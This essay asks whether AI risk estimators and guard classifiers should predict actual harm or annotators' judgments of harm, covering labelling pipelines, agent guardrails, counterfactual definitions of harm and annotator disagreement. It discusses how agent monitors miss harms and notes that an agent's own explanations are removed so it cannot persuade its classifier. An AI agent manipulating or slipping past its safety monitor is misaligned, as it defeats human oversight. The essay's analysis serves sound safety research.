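# Should a risk-estimating AI predict actual harm or predicted human judgments of harm?

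## Two things a harm score can mean

A risk estimator is an AI system that outputs a probability or score of harm for a proposed action, message or decision. Online platforms use risk estimators to filter posts and chatbot replies. Hospitals score patients for their chance of dying or deteriorating, and welfare agencies score reports of child neglect to decide which to investigate first. A newer use is as a guardrail for AI agents, which are language models that run commands, edit files and send messages on a user's behalf. The guardrail blocks the agent's proposed output or sends it back when the estimated risk is too high.

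A developer can build a risk-estimating AI to predict whether a specified harm will happen (an outcome target) or whether people would judge the item harmful (a judgment target). The two usually agree, which makes them easy to confuse. For example, a request for help making nerve gas is dangerous, and nearly everyone would say so. But they can differ when a command that looks routine wipes the only copy of a database, or when an alarming paragraph in a crime novel hurts nobody.

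Outcome prediction has a long history. The machine learning textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) opens with the life table that the astronomer Edmund Halley made in 1693 from the parish records of Breslau. The table has 445 people aged 40 and 436 aged 41, which puts a forty-year-old's chance of dying within the year at about 2%. Halley used such odds to price annuities. He calculated them from recorded deaths rather than anyone's opinion. Developers of content filters have no comparable record of harm, so they mostly collect opinions about what is harmful.

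### How a guard classifier gets its labels

Most estimators that screen chatbots are guard classifiers, which are language models trained to sort text into safe and unsafe. A current example, NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026), takes a user's prompt and, optionally, an image and the chatbot's reply. It labels the prompt and the reply separately. If a user asks how to steal money from a building and the chatbot declines to help, the correct output is "unsafe" for the prompt and "safe" for the reply.

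Training starts from a written policy. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) lists the hazards that NVIDIA's model uses, with twelve core categories, such as violence and harassment, and nine finer ones, such as fraud and malware. Annotators, who are people or models standing in for them, then applied the list to examples. An annotator gives each example a harm label, which is the recorded verdict that a developer uses to train or test a model. For AEGIS2.0, a team of 12 people produced 86,736 annotations, at least three per example, and the majority decided. Agreement between them was about 74%. Each person labelled a conversation as a whole, so a polite refusal could be marked unsafe because of the request before it. To correct for this, three language models voted on the reply alone wherever the people had voted "unsafe".

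For the 2026 model, NVIDIA again used human annotators and filled gaps with synthetic examples, some of them labelled by language models. Training adjusts the classifier's weights to make its outputs match the labels, and testing measures how often they match on examples held back from training. On the AEGIS2.0 benchmark, the model matches 85% of the prompt labels. No step records whether anybody came to harm, so the 85% is a rate of agreement with annotators.

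Other developers have cut out much of the human labelling. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard classifier with a corpus of 1.26 million prompts, which its developers generated from a written "constitution" of 46 policies. Each label was chosen before its example was written. For every harmful subcategory, they also generated a harmless twin with the same subject and vocabulary, so a request for help with arson has a counterpart about investigating fires. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) presents models that read the policy when they are used, so a customer can change the rules without retraining. OpenAI trained the internal tool behind them on policy-labelling tasks and rewarded consistent judgments, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*. All of these systems have a judgment target, whether the verdict comes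 from a crowd, a model or a rulebook.

It also matters whether the label is on the prompt or the reply, because a chatbot can reply safely to a harmful prompt. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) examines 41,944 pairs of prompts and replies from seven models. A language model judged at least 93% of the replies to prompts labelled "malicious" to be safe, so even this figure compares one judgment with another.

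### Guardrails on agents

A guardrail on an agent seems closer to an outcome target because it examines actions. In *OSGuard* (2026), a safety test for agents that operate a computer, the guardrail receives the user's instruction, the current state of the interface and the candidate action, then allows or blocks the action before it runs. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a similar check. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists more than twenty default rules on what to block, such as mass deletion of cloud storage, and an instruction to look past a command's surface text and evaluate its real-world impact.

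That instruction is about outcomes, but much of the evidence for the classifier consists of people's judgments. Its test set of 52 real dangerous actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a larger trial in which 1,053 paid testers each encountered one planted, clearly dangerous command during a coding session. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, and the classifier blocked 89%. No planted command ran, so both figures measure agreement with the trial's designers. Their opinion is a fair stand-in for harm when commands are this blatant, but it would be a weaker one for subtler commands.

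*CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) scores policy violations and real-world harm separately, then adds the scores. One language model argues that a chatbot's reply is dangerous, another defends it, and a third gives it one to three points for breaking policy and one to three for plausible routes to real-world harm. A total of four means "borderline", whether the reply breaks a clear rule but poses little practical danger or breaks no rule but is very dangerous. The system is tested against annotators' harm labels, so a more accurate score for practical danger improves its results only when it brings the verdict closer to those labels.

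### The two targets in symbols

Let a be the proposed action and x the context, meaning whatever the estimator has to go on, such as the user's instruction and the state of the machine. Let H be the event that the specified harm occurs. The outcome target is

P(H | do(a), x)

which is the chance of harm H if someone takes action a in context x.

The expression do(a), from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality, distinguishes carrying out an action from seeing it in the records. It refers to what happens if someone steps in and takes the action here, regardless of what would normally lead people to take it or not. Suppose engineers delete 1,000 old folders in a year, each after checking that nobody needs it, and 5 of the deletions destroy something valuable. The rate of harm among recorded deletions is 0.5%. If an agent then starts deleting old folders without checking, and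 one folder in ten holds something valuable, its rate of harm is 10%. An estimator trained on the engineers' records would put the agent's risk twenty times too low, unless x included whether anyone had checked.

The judgment target is

P(J = 1 | a, x)

where J is 1 if an annotator who is looking at the item calls it harmful, and 0 otherwise. No do() appears, because nobody has to carry out the action; the annotator reads a description of it. The value depends on who the annotators are, what instructions they follow and how much of x they get to see. A developer who hires a different team changes the target, though the consequences of the action stay the same.

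A score of 0.3 can therefore mean that about 30 in 100 such actions do damage, if it forecasts outcomes, or that about 30 in 100 annotators would object, if it forecasts judgments. An action that is certain to do damage could still score 0.3 as a judgment forecast if most people fail to notice the damage.

An estimator is calibrated if events it gives probability p happen in about a fraction p of cases. If it gives 0.3 to a thousand actions, the event should follow in about 300 of them. A claim of calibration has to name the event, because an estimator can be well calibrated for J and badly calibrated for H. *Safety-Flag* (2026), for example, tests the calibration of language models as content moderators, but good calibration on any such test applies to harm only to the extent that the test's labels match actual harm. Calibration is also not enough by itself, because an estimator that gives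 every action the average rate of harm is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose between actions.

### One thousand actions

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions. Annotators read all of them and flag 40 as harmful. Every action then runs, and somebody records what happens.

| | Harm followed | No harm followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Not flagged | 12 | 948 | 960 |
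| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

A developer now builds an estimator that predicts the flags perfectly. It scores 100% on the usual test for guard classifiers. Measured against actual harm, it catches 8 of the 20 cases, and 32 of its 40 alarms are false. It agrees with the record of harm on 956 of the 1,000 actions, fewer than the 980 on which an estimator that never raised an alarm would agree.

The annotators' judgments in this example are useful, since the actions they flagged were 16 times as likely to lead to harm as those they passed (20% versus 1.25%). If each flagged action really carried a one-in-five chance of harm, blocking all 40 could be good policy, so the 32 false alarms are not necessarily mistakes. The 12 missed harms are the more serious problem. The estimator already predicts the flags without error, so more labels of the same kind, or a larger model trained on them, cannot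 recover any of the 12. Whether an estimator trained to predict outcomes would do better depends on whether anything in x distinguishes those 12 actions from the other 948 unflagged ones, which the table doesn't show.

The example also shows how a predictor calibrated for the wrong event can mislead an operator. The perfect predictor of flags gives probability 1 to the flagged actions and 0 to the rest. These are the correct probabilities for J, but the probabilities for H are 0.2 and 0.0125, and the operator needs those to set a sensible threshold. If a harm is fifty times as bad as a block, blocking is worthwhile whenever the chance of harm exceeds 2%, so the operator should block the flagged actions and let the others run. If a harm is a hundred times as bad, the threshold drops to 1%, and even the unflagged actions are too risky to run without a further check. Scores of 1 and 0 would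 lead the operator to the same decision in both cases.

### The first-glance case for each

Labels for the judgment target are plentiful and quick to produce, which is a large practical advantage. Twelve people labelled the whole of AEGIS2.0, and HaloGuard's developers generated over a million labelled prompts. Real dangerous actions are much scarcer. Anthropic had only 52 in its test set, because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session and somebody has to capture and label it. An annotator can also judge an action today even if its effects may take years to appear. Harm is also partly a matter of values. NVIDIA tests its model under custom policies for a public prosecutor, a book publisher and a film producer, among others. A detailed description of a killing may be ordinary work for all three but out of place in a children's game. Counting consequences can't settle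 whether an insult, a loss of privacy or a broken promise is a harm, so somebody has to judge that before H can be defined for an outcome target.

One reason to predict actual harm is that annotators' judgments are unreliable. Annotators make mistakes even about what is in front of them. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) measured their agreement on borderline prompts at 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) separates several causes of disagreement. Annotators also get tired. In Anthropic's trial, testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Annotators, including models, can also be misled, so Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations from what its classifier reads to prevent the agent from persuading it to make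 a bad decision. Most importantly, annotators can't see the future. *StepGuard* (2026), which tests a guard that checks each of an agent's tool calls before it runs, attributes 17.5% of the guard's misses to risks that spread over several steps, where no single action looks harmful. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio focuses on the event itself and proposes an upper bound on the probability that an action will violate a safety specification. Bengio later included this idea in the Scientist AI proposal. Bengio also doubts that people could label enough situations to teach a machine what such a specification means, and suggests that the machine learn to interpret the written specification as statements about the world and assign probabilities to them.

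## What counts as actual harm

So far, the harm event H in an outcome target has been a simple one, such as a wiped database. But "actual harm" can mean a bad outcome, an outcome the action caused, or an outcome worse than some baseline. A developer has to choose among these meanings before an estimator can predict actual harm.

Suppose an agent runs a clean-up command on a company's server at midnight, and by morning the customer database is gone. The loss is a bad outcome, whatever caused it. The agent's action caused it if the command deleted the database, but not if a disk failed overnight. The outcome is worse than a baseline if the company would still have its database had the agent taken a specified alternative, such as doing nothing. Suppose the command did delete the database, but a disk failure would have destroyed it at 1 a.m. anyway. Then the command caused the loss, but by morning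 the company is no worse off than if the agent had done nothing.

The formula P(H | do(a), x) uses the first meaning, so it includes cases where the bad outcome would have happened regardless. For a patient in intensive care, the chance of death may be high whatever the doctors do, so a high score doesn't show that a treatment is dangerous. Subtracting the chance of the same outcome under a baseline action b gives the change in risk:

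P(H | do(a), x) − P(H | do(b), x)

The change in risk is an average over everyone in context x, so it is zero if a treatment kills ten patients and saves ten others. To count those ten deaths, a definition of harm must compare each person's outcome with what would otherwise have happened to them.

### Harm measured against a baseline action

The most widely accepted account of harm in philosophy holds that an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) turned this account into a formula in *Counterfactual harm*. They start from a causal model, a set of equations for how each variable depends on the others and on background factors, such as a patient's genes. The user also supplies a utility function, which scores how good each outcome is for the person, and a baseline for comparison, called the default action.

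The calculation begins with the action and its outcome, which give some information about the person's background factors. The next step swaps in the baseline action, keeps those factors as they were, and works out what would have happened. Harm is the amount by which the person would have been better off, or zero if they would not have been. For outcomes that are simply life or death, the expected harm of action a is

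P(Y_b = 1, Y_a = 0)

where Y_a is 1 if the person would live under action a, and Y_b is 1 if they would live under the baseline b. It is the share of people who would die under the action but live under the baseline.

Richens and colleagues illustrate the formula with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom then die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20% through an allergic reaction. Either way, 80% of patients live. To work out the harm, they assume three independent traits: 50% of patients are robust enough to survive untreated, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. Among 100 patients, that gives:

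| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Live with or without treatment | 50 | 40 |
| Live only if treated | 30 | 40 |
| Live only if untreated | 0 | 10 |
| Die with or without treatment | 20 | 10 |
| Total who live if treated | 80 | 80 |

The ten patients in the third row are both robust and allergic (50% × 20%). An estimator that forecasts deaths would give both treatments a risk of 20%, but the counterfactual harm, measured against no treatment, is 0% for treatment 1 and 10% for treatment 2. According to Richens and colleagues, doctors systematically prefer treatment 1 for this reason.

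They also proved that an action's expected benefit minus its expected harm always equals the change in expected utility. Here the sums are 30 − 0 and 40 − 10, so anyone who only maximises survival is indifferent between the treatments. To break the tie, they subtract λ times the harm from utility, where λ measures how averse the user is to causing harm. They tried this on a model of the antipsychotic aripiprazole, built from randomised trials. With λ at 100, the best dose fell from 19.3 to 17.3 mg a day. In the same model, a lower dose could remove 90% of the expected harm while losing 2% of the drug's effect. If these figures are right, the choice of definition has practical consequences, but the figures depend on the model's assumptions about how the same patient would respond to different doses.

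### Harm as causing an outcome below a default

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, build their definition on causation. They set a default utility, meaning a level of well-being that the person can reasonably expect. An action harms the person if it meets two conditions:

- The outcome is worse than the default.
- Taking this action rather than some available alternative caused this outcome rather than a better one.

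"Caused" has a technical meaning here. Under the everyday "but for" test, an action caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. Beckers and colleagues use a broader test that Halpern developed with Pearl. It also checks whether changing the action changes the outcome, but it lets the user hold other facts at their actual values. They add a third condition for what they call strict harm, which rules out cases where the alternative would really have turned out worse.

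The two definitions give different figures for the two treatments. In *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022), treatment 1 harms 16% of patients and treatment 2 harms 20%. Everyone who dies under treatment 2 dies of the treatment, so it harms all 20%, including the half who would have died of the disease anyway. The default is being cured, so giving a patient the wrong one of two good treatments also counts as harm. Treatment 1 kills nobody, but 20% of patients die after it, and four-fifths of those, or 16% of all patients, would have lived on treatment 2.

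Much of the disagreement is about the baseline. Beckers and colleagues object that if the baseline is no treatment, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody, so doing nothing ranks above treatment 2. That ranking holds for a doctor who only minimises harm. Under the formula with a harm penalty, treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ and no treatment scores 0.5, so treatment 2 scores higher if λ is below 3. Richens and colleagues reply that any action has zero harm compared with itself, which doesn't make it a good action. They add that medicine normally measures a drug's harms against a placebo. If a drug works less well than a rival for some patients, people call it less effective for them rather than harmful.

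Beckers and colleagues also describe a doctor who prescribes the standard medication to a patient who then has a rare and terrible allergic reaction. If the baseline is standard practice, the formula gives zero harm, because the doctor followed standard practice. Richens and colleagues answer that the natural baseline for this question is no medication, which gives the expected verdict that the medication harmed the patient. This answer works, but someone has to pick the baseline to suit the question.

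### Hard cases

**A victim who would have been hurt anyway.** Beckers and colleagues discuss a case by the philosopher Ben Bradley. Batman drops dead of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball that would have killed him hits his body. He would have died either way, so by a plain comparison with the baseline, the heart attack did not harm him. The midnight deletion has the same structure. Under the broader test of causation, we can hold fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill Batman. He would then have lived without the heart attack, so the heart attack caused his death and harmed him.

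Richens and colleagues deal with such cases by counting only the effects along chosen causal routes. If a thief steals Bob's golf clubs just before a second thief would have, their method counts Bob's direct loss from the first theft and leaves out the fact that it prevented the second. They also give two stories with identical causal equations. In one, a thief takes $1 from Bob, which happens to stop another thief from taking $2. In the other, a bystander shoots a captive who is about to be tortured to death. Most people would say that the thief harmed Bob and that the bystander did not, on balance, harm the captive. To get both answers, Richens and colleagues count only the direct effect in the first story and the total effect in the second. Beckers and colleagues object that this lets the modeller tailor the result, with no principle for choosing the routes.

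The broader test can also give counterintuitive results. Richens and colleagues imagine a soldier drowning in a river while two enemy snipers watch. One sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer on the bank attempts a rescue, and the other will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays put, and the second sniper kills the soldier. The officer could not have saved him. But if someone applying the test holds fixed that the first sniper did not fire, a rescue would have succeeded, so the officer's decision counts as a cause of the death and therefore as a harm. Neither approach matches intuition in every case without some guidance.

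**Failing to help.** Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs and decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but few people would say that Batman harmed him. Both definitions can match this judgment by making "no clubs" the baseline or the default. If Robin is Batman's caddy and has received new clubs every season for years, the default becomes getting clubs, and keeping them counts as harm. Beckers and colleagues make the same point about a customer who leaves no tip. This harms a waiter in the United States, where tips are a large part of the income, but not in European countries where nobody expects one, even though the physical events are the same. Similarly, whether a chatbot harms a user by refusing to answer a medical question depends on whether the user was entitled to an answer.

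Which of two options is less harmful can depend on the default they are compared with, even when the probabilities and outcomes stay the same. *Quantifying Harm* describes a patient who can take medication that keeps them stable but unwell, or have surgery that will probably cure them but might kill them. If the default is full health, medication is more harmful as long as surgery is more likely to cure than to kill, because medication leaves the patient short of that default. If the patient has got used to living on the medication and that becomes the default, medication does no harm and only surgery risks harm.

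Whether an action counts as harm also depends on which alternatives are considered. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that finds a stationary car in its path, with eight seconds until a crash. It steers into a safety fence and injures Bob, the driver. The manufacturer built the car to choose between the fence and a worse collision, so it can argue that steering into the fence was not strictly harmful. Bob says the car could have alerted him and he would have swerved around the obstacle. If the model includes that third option, the car strictly harmed him. Bob and the manufacturer disagree about whether alerting him was a real option, and the definition does not settle that.

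### Why a perfect trial can't measure counterfactual harm

Even after everyone agrees on a baseline, it may be impossible to tell from data how much counterfactual harm an action does. Suppose a very large randomised trial finds that 20% of patients die with a treatment and 30% die without it. The treatment clearly lowers the death rate, but we can't tell from these results how many patients it kills who would otherwise have lived.

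Let k be the share of patients who would die if treated and live if not. Let s be the share who would live if treated and die if not, and e the share who would die either way. The deaths in the treated group are the patients in k and e, and the deaths in the untreated group are those in s and e:

k + e = 20%

s + e = 30%

There are two equations and three unknowns. The share e can be anything from 0 to 20%, so k, which is 20% − e, can also be anything from 0 to 20%. Each row of this table describes 100 patients who would produce exactly the same trial results:

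| | Killed by treatment (k) | Saved by treatment (s) | Die either way (e) | Live either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one harmed | 0 | 10 | 20 | 70 |
| The two outcomes are independent | 14 | 24 | 6 | 56 |
| Most harm possible | 20 | 30 | 0 | 50 |

A larger trial would measure the 20% and the 30% more precisely, but it could not distinguish these populations. Each patient is either treated or untreated, so the trial never shows what would have happened to the same patient in the other group.

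The general rule follows from the same reasoning. Call the death rate p₁ with treatment and p₀ without. Everyone in k dies if treated, so k cannot exceed p₁. Everyone in k lives if untreated, so k cannot exceed 1 − p₀. And if the treatment raises the death rate, it must kill at least enough people to account for the rise. Therefore

max(0, p₁ − p₀) ≤ k ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀)

Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proved that these bounds are the tightest that the two rates allow and showed how to narrow them with information about individuals. Suppose a blood test divides the patients in the trial into two equal groups. In the first, 35% die with treatment and 10% without; in the second, 5% die with treatment and 50% without. The overall rates are still 20% and 30%, but the group rates imply that the treatment kills between 25% and 35% of the first group and between 0 and 5% of the second, or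 12.5% to 20% overall. Doctors can also use the test to avoid treating the first group. Kallus found that the range shrinks to a single number only in special cases, such as when everyone with the same recorded characteristics has the same outcome without treatment.

The bounds also apply to treatments 1 and 2. In a trial of either, 20% of treated patients and 50% of untreated patients would die, so the harm from each treatment could be anywhere from 0 to 20%. The 10% figure for treatment 2 comes from assuming that allergy and robustness are independent. If every allergic patient were robust, the harm would be 20%, and if none were, it would be zero. The figures are correct for the model, but a trial that recorded only treatments and deaths could not confirm them.

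Researchers can get a single number for the rate of harm by adding an assumption. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) studied AI systems that give an expert a shortlist of possible answers and require the expert to choose from it. The system does harm when an expert who would have been right alone gets the answer wrong with the shortlist. They assume that removing wrong options never turns an expert's right answer into a wrong one. Harm then occurs only when the shortlist omits the right answer and the expert would have found it alone. Researchers can count those cases from experts' unaided answers. But nobody can test the assumption, because that would require the same expert to face the same case for the first time twice. A weaker assumption about average success rates is testable, but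 it gives only bounds on the rate of harm.

With software, an engineer can come close to observing both outcomes for the same case by copying a machine, running a command on only one copy, and comparing the results. This works only if the effects stay inside the machine, which rules out actions like emailing a person.

Accurate forecasts therefore do not guarantee that a risk estimator's harm scores are accurate. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) found that even when an AI correctly predicts the effects of every action available to it, an observer could only put bounds on how much counterfactual harm the AI expects its actions to do. So two estimators could agree on every forecast of deaths but disagree about how many of those deaths are counterfactual harm, and no record of outcomes would show which was right.

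### How much of an outcome target is a choice

Predicting actual harm also relies on human judgment, which makes it less distinct from predicting opinions. To calculate counterfactual harm, somebody has to supply a utility function, a baseline, a list of alternatives and an assumption about how each person's outcomes under those alternatives are related. None of these is in the record of what happened. Beckers and colleagues accept this and regard it as a strength. Two people who disagree about whether euthanasia harms a patient in great pain may agree on every fact and differ only on the default against which harm is measured. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026), which derives bounds on direct and indirect harm, calls notions of harm "inherently normative". On this view, what an estimator of "actual harm" predicts depends partly on its developer's values, so two developers could score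 the same action differently without either being wrong about the facts.

A defender of outcome targets can reply by narrowing the target to events that people can check, such as "the patient dies within thirty days" or "the company loses data that it cannot restore from a backup." An estimator can forecast such an event under each available action and, once someone has acted, an operator can score the forecast for that action against what happened. This requires no assumption about what would have happened to the same person under another action. A randomised trial can also measure the change in risk, because it directly measures the event's rate under each action.

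Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, defend a definition of this kind, which they call interventionist harm. A treatment is harmful in this sense if its expected utility is lower than that of the current standard treatment. They also argue that counterfactual harm can give incoherent advice. In their invented tuberculosis example, the possible outcomes from worst to best are death, infection resistant to strong drugs, infection resistant to weak drugs, latent infection, cure with side effects, and cure without them. The options are:

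- No treatment: one-sixth of patients die, and the rest stay latent.
- Strong antibiotics: half end up with the infection that resists strong drugs, and half are cured with side effects.
- Weak antibiotics: five-sixths end up with the infection that resists weak drugs, and one-sixth are cured without side effects.

Strong antibiotics leave at least half of patients better off than no treatment, and weak antibiotics leave at least half better off than strong ones. But weak antibiotics leave at least two-thirds of patients worse off than no treatment. A doctor who switches whenever a new treatment helps at least as many people as it harms would go from no treatment to strong antibiotics to weak ones, and end up with a treatment that is worse than none by the same rule. Expected utility can never rank options in a circle like this. If each outcome scores one to six points by rank, all three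 options average 3.5.

The drawback of this reply is that it gives no way to distinguish treatment 1 from treatment 2. Someone who thinks that killing a patient is worse than failing to save one will want to know about the ten patients in the table, even if the data give only a range. *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions* (2026) considers how to choose a policy under a limit on counterfactual harm when the data only partly determine that harm. A cautious planner could choose a policy that keeps the top of the range within the limit.

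This matters more when the baseline is more dangerous. By the formula above, counterfactual harm lies between p₁ − p₀ and p₁ whenever the action raises the risk and p₁ + p₀ is no more than 1. Suppose deleting an unchecked folder destroys something valuable 10% of the time, and leaving the folder alone loses it 0.1% of the time. Then the counterfactual harm is between 9.9% and 10%, so a plain forecast of data loss measures it well enough. Doing nothing is similarly safe for most commands that a guardrail screens, so the philosophical disputes make little difference to the score. They matter more in medicine, where untreated patients often die, and for dangerous information that a user could easily find elsewhere. Even there, a guardrail can compare releasing an answer with withholding it by using an ordinary forecast for each.

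An outcome target also involves judgment, but at a different point from a judgment target. The developer makes the value judgment once, in writing, by specifying the event before the estimator makes any forecasts. After that, the label for each case depends on what happens, not on an annotator's opinion. The specification can still be bad, as when an estimator that forecasts only deaths gives a low score to an action that is sure to blind someone but unlikely to kill anyone.

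## What a human judgment of harm measures

When an AI is trained to predict human judgments of harm, by contrast, annotators make a value judgment about every example. Their labels depend on how the developer words the question, what they can see and who they are. Several studies show that these effects can be large.

### How the question is put

Suppose an office bans outfits with high skin exposure. A developer could ask annotators whether a photo shows high skin exposure and have software apply the ban, or show them the rule and ask whether the outfit breaks it. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found that the two methods give different answers, even though the rule depends only on skin exposure.

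Researchers wrote four simple codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, rules for dogs in an apartment building, and guidelines for comments on a forum. Each code banned three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each code they collected 2,000 images or comments, and 20 people labelled every item under each of two conditions. In the factual condition, people said which features were present without seeing the rule, and the researchers recorded a violation if a person reported at least one feature. In the normative condition, people read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then picked the features that justified their answer.

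The factual labels produced more violations under all four codes. The share of annotators whose answers amounted to a violation was 15 to 20 percentage points higher for meals and dogs, and less than 8 points higher for clothing and comments. The difference was statistically significant for 38% of individual meals but only 3.5% of comments. Among the meals on which annotators in the factual condition disagreed, it was significant for 63%.

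People who had read the rule were also less likely to report the banned features themselves. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that these people gave the benefit of the doubt in close cases. Calling a medium-sized dog "large" is a minor error in a description, but under the pet code it could leave the owner without a home. The researchers also tested other explanations. The gap remained when they told people in the factual condition what the labels were about, such as whether clothes could be worn in an office. Asking whether an item complied with the rule, rather than whether it violated the rule, made no significant difference, and neither did the order of the questions.

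Models trained on the factual labels flagged more violations than human judges did. Using these labels reduced accuracy about as much as corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding at least half of the training data. So a developer who asks annotators to tick features, then blocks any item with a ticked feature, will probably block more than the same annotators would want. The codes were invented and all the participants came from one crowdsourcing site, so the size of the gap may differ elsewhere.

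Small changes in a question's wording can affect harm ratings. For *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), Rastogi, Teh and colleagues recruited 637 people to rate 1,000 AI-generated images, each shown with its prompt. Everyone answered both "How harmful do you find this?" and "How harmful would others find this?" Average ratings were lower on the first question, and groups differed more. For example, a Black annotator gave a higher rating than a white annotator with probability 0.57 on the first question and 0.53 on the second. If a form asks only "Is this harmful?", each annotator must choose which of the two questions to answer.

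### What annotators see and who they are

A chatbot's reply can look harmless until an annotator reads the messages before it. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, therefore label whole conversations. They give each conversation two labels, one for whether someone tries to cause or obtain harm and one for whether harmful material appears. Like separate labels for prompt and reply, the two labels distinguish a harmful request that the chatbot refuses from one that it fulfils. They also cover cases where the user means no harm, such as a request to summarise a forum thread that organises abuse against a real person.

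Most datasets have three to five labels per example, too few to show how opinion divides. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 123 people in the United States label the same 350 conversations, in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. Removing careless annotators left 104 verdicts per conversation. Each person answered 16 questions on topics such as bias and misinformation, and a single "yes" made the verdict "unsafe". About 60% of the verdicts were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

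The company's safety experts also labelled these conversations, and they disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of them. The experts chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" in 30% of conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%. An estimator that predicted the crowd's majority perfectly would therefore agree with the experts only 66% of the time. The dataset doesn't record harm, so it can't be used to determine who was right. The experts also write the annotators' guidelines, so their labels may reflect company policy as much as better knowledge of what is dangerous.

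Some of the disagreement follows from people's backgrounds. Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five and found 24 to 28 images that South Asian, Latino or Black annotators would probably flag as biased and everyone else would probably pass. Two automatic classifiers and annotators trained in the safety policy also missed many of the images that the diverse pool flagged as biased.

But ratings usually depend more on an item's content than on who is judging it. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate 150 mostly borderline prompts for harm, from 0 to 100. Features of the prompts explained 27% of the variation in ratings. Features of the annotators, such as education and experience of online abuse, explained 2%, or 7% when the researchers included combinations of traits. Prompts involving crime, self-harm or harm to children got higher ratings, and those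 involving psychological or social harm got lower ones. An estimator trained on these ratings would learn to treat psychological harm as less serious, whether or not it is.

### Turning many verdicts into one score

Developers usually combine annotators' verdicts by majority vote. They can also keep the share of annotators who objected, or model each annotator separately and choose whose views to count. These methods can give very different scores for the same item.

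Suppose 40% of all potential annotators would call a comment harmful. They include 80% of a group that the comment insults, which makes up a fifth of the pool, and 30% of everyone else. The correct scores are:

| What the classifier predicts | Score |
|---|---|
| Share of annotators who object | 0.40 |
| Chance that most of 5 random annotators object | 0.32 |
| Chance that most of 101 random annotators object | 0.02 |
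| Share who object on a panel with half its seats for the insulted group | 0.55 |

None of these is the chance that the comment does harm. The way a classifier learns from shares shows why. If 40% of annotators object and the classifier outputs q, a standard training penalty is

−0.4 log q − 0.6 log(1 − q)

which is smallest when q = 0.4. Training therefore pushes the score towards the share of objectors, and the consequences of the comment appear nowhere in the formula. So a toxicity score of 0.4 from this classifier means that about 40% of annotators would object, whether the item is a crude joke that hurts nobody or a medical answer with a dangerous dose that most of them overlooked. To turn the score into a chance of harm, somebody would have to record how often harm follows items that score about 0.4.

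In *Jury Learning* (2022), Gordon, Patel and colleagues object to majority voting because it discards the views of minorities, including the people abuse most often targets. They report that a classifier's score on one toxicity task fell from 0.95 to 0.73 when the test properly counted labels from outside the majority (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). They think the share of people who object is a better measure but still incomplete, because it doesn't show who objects.

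Their alternative is to train a model to predict how each annotator in a dataset would label a new comment. The developer then specifies a jury, such as six men and six women divided equally among four ethnic groups. The system fills the seats with simulated annotators who fit the description, predicts their votes, repeats this with other jurors and reports a typical result. Eighteen online community moderators designed juries that had 2.9 times the usual proportion of non-white jurors, and 14% of the classifications changed.

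Modelling individuals also makes predictions more accurate. Li and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4.1 one person's ratings of 100 prompts and asked it to predict that person's ratings of 50 others. Its predictions were off by about 20 points out of 100 on average, compared with about 25 when it was given everyone's average ratings instead.

Whether a better jury brings the score closer to actual harm depends on the kind of harm. If the harm of an insult is the distress it causes, objections from the people it targets are direct evidence of harm, and a jury that includes more of those people should be more accurate. Varying the jurors' ages and ethnic groups won't help them predict that a command will delete a database unless some of them understand the command. A developer could also choose a jury to get the verdict it wants, though jury learning makes that choice visible.

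### Disagreement among experts

Developers often turn to experts when ordinary annotators lack the knowledge to judge, but experts also disagree. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 chatbot replies to people in serious mental health situations. Two clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time.

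Whether 75% agreement is good depends on how often the clinicians would agree by chance. If half of the replies are undesirable, two clinicians who label at random in those proportions agree 50% of the time, so 75% is halfway from chance to perfect agreement. If only a fifth are undesirable, they agree by chance 68% of the time, and 75% is only about a fifth of the way. OpenAI calls the clinicians' reliability "fair".

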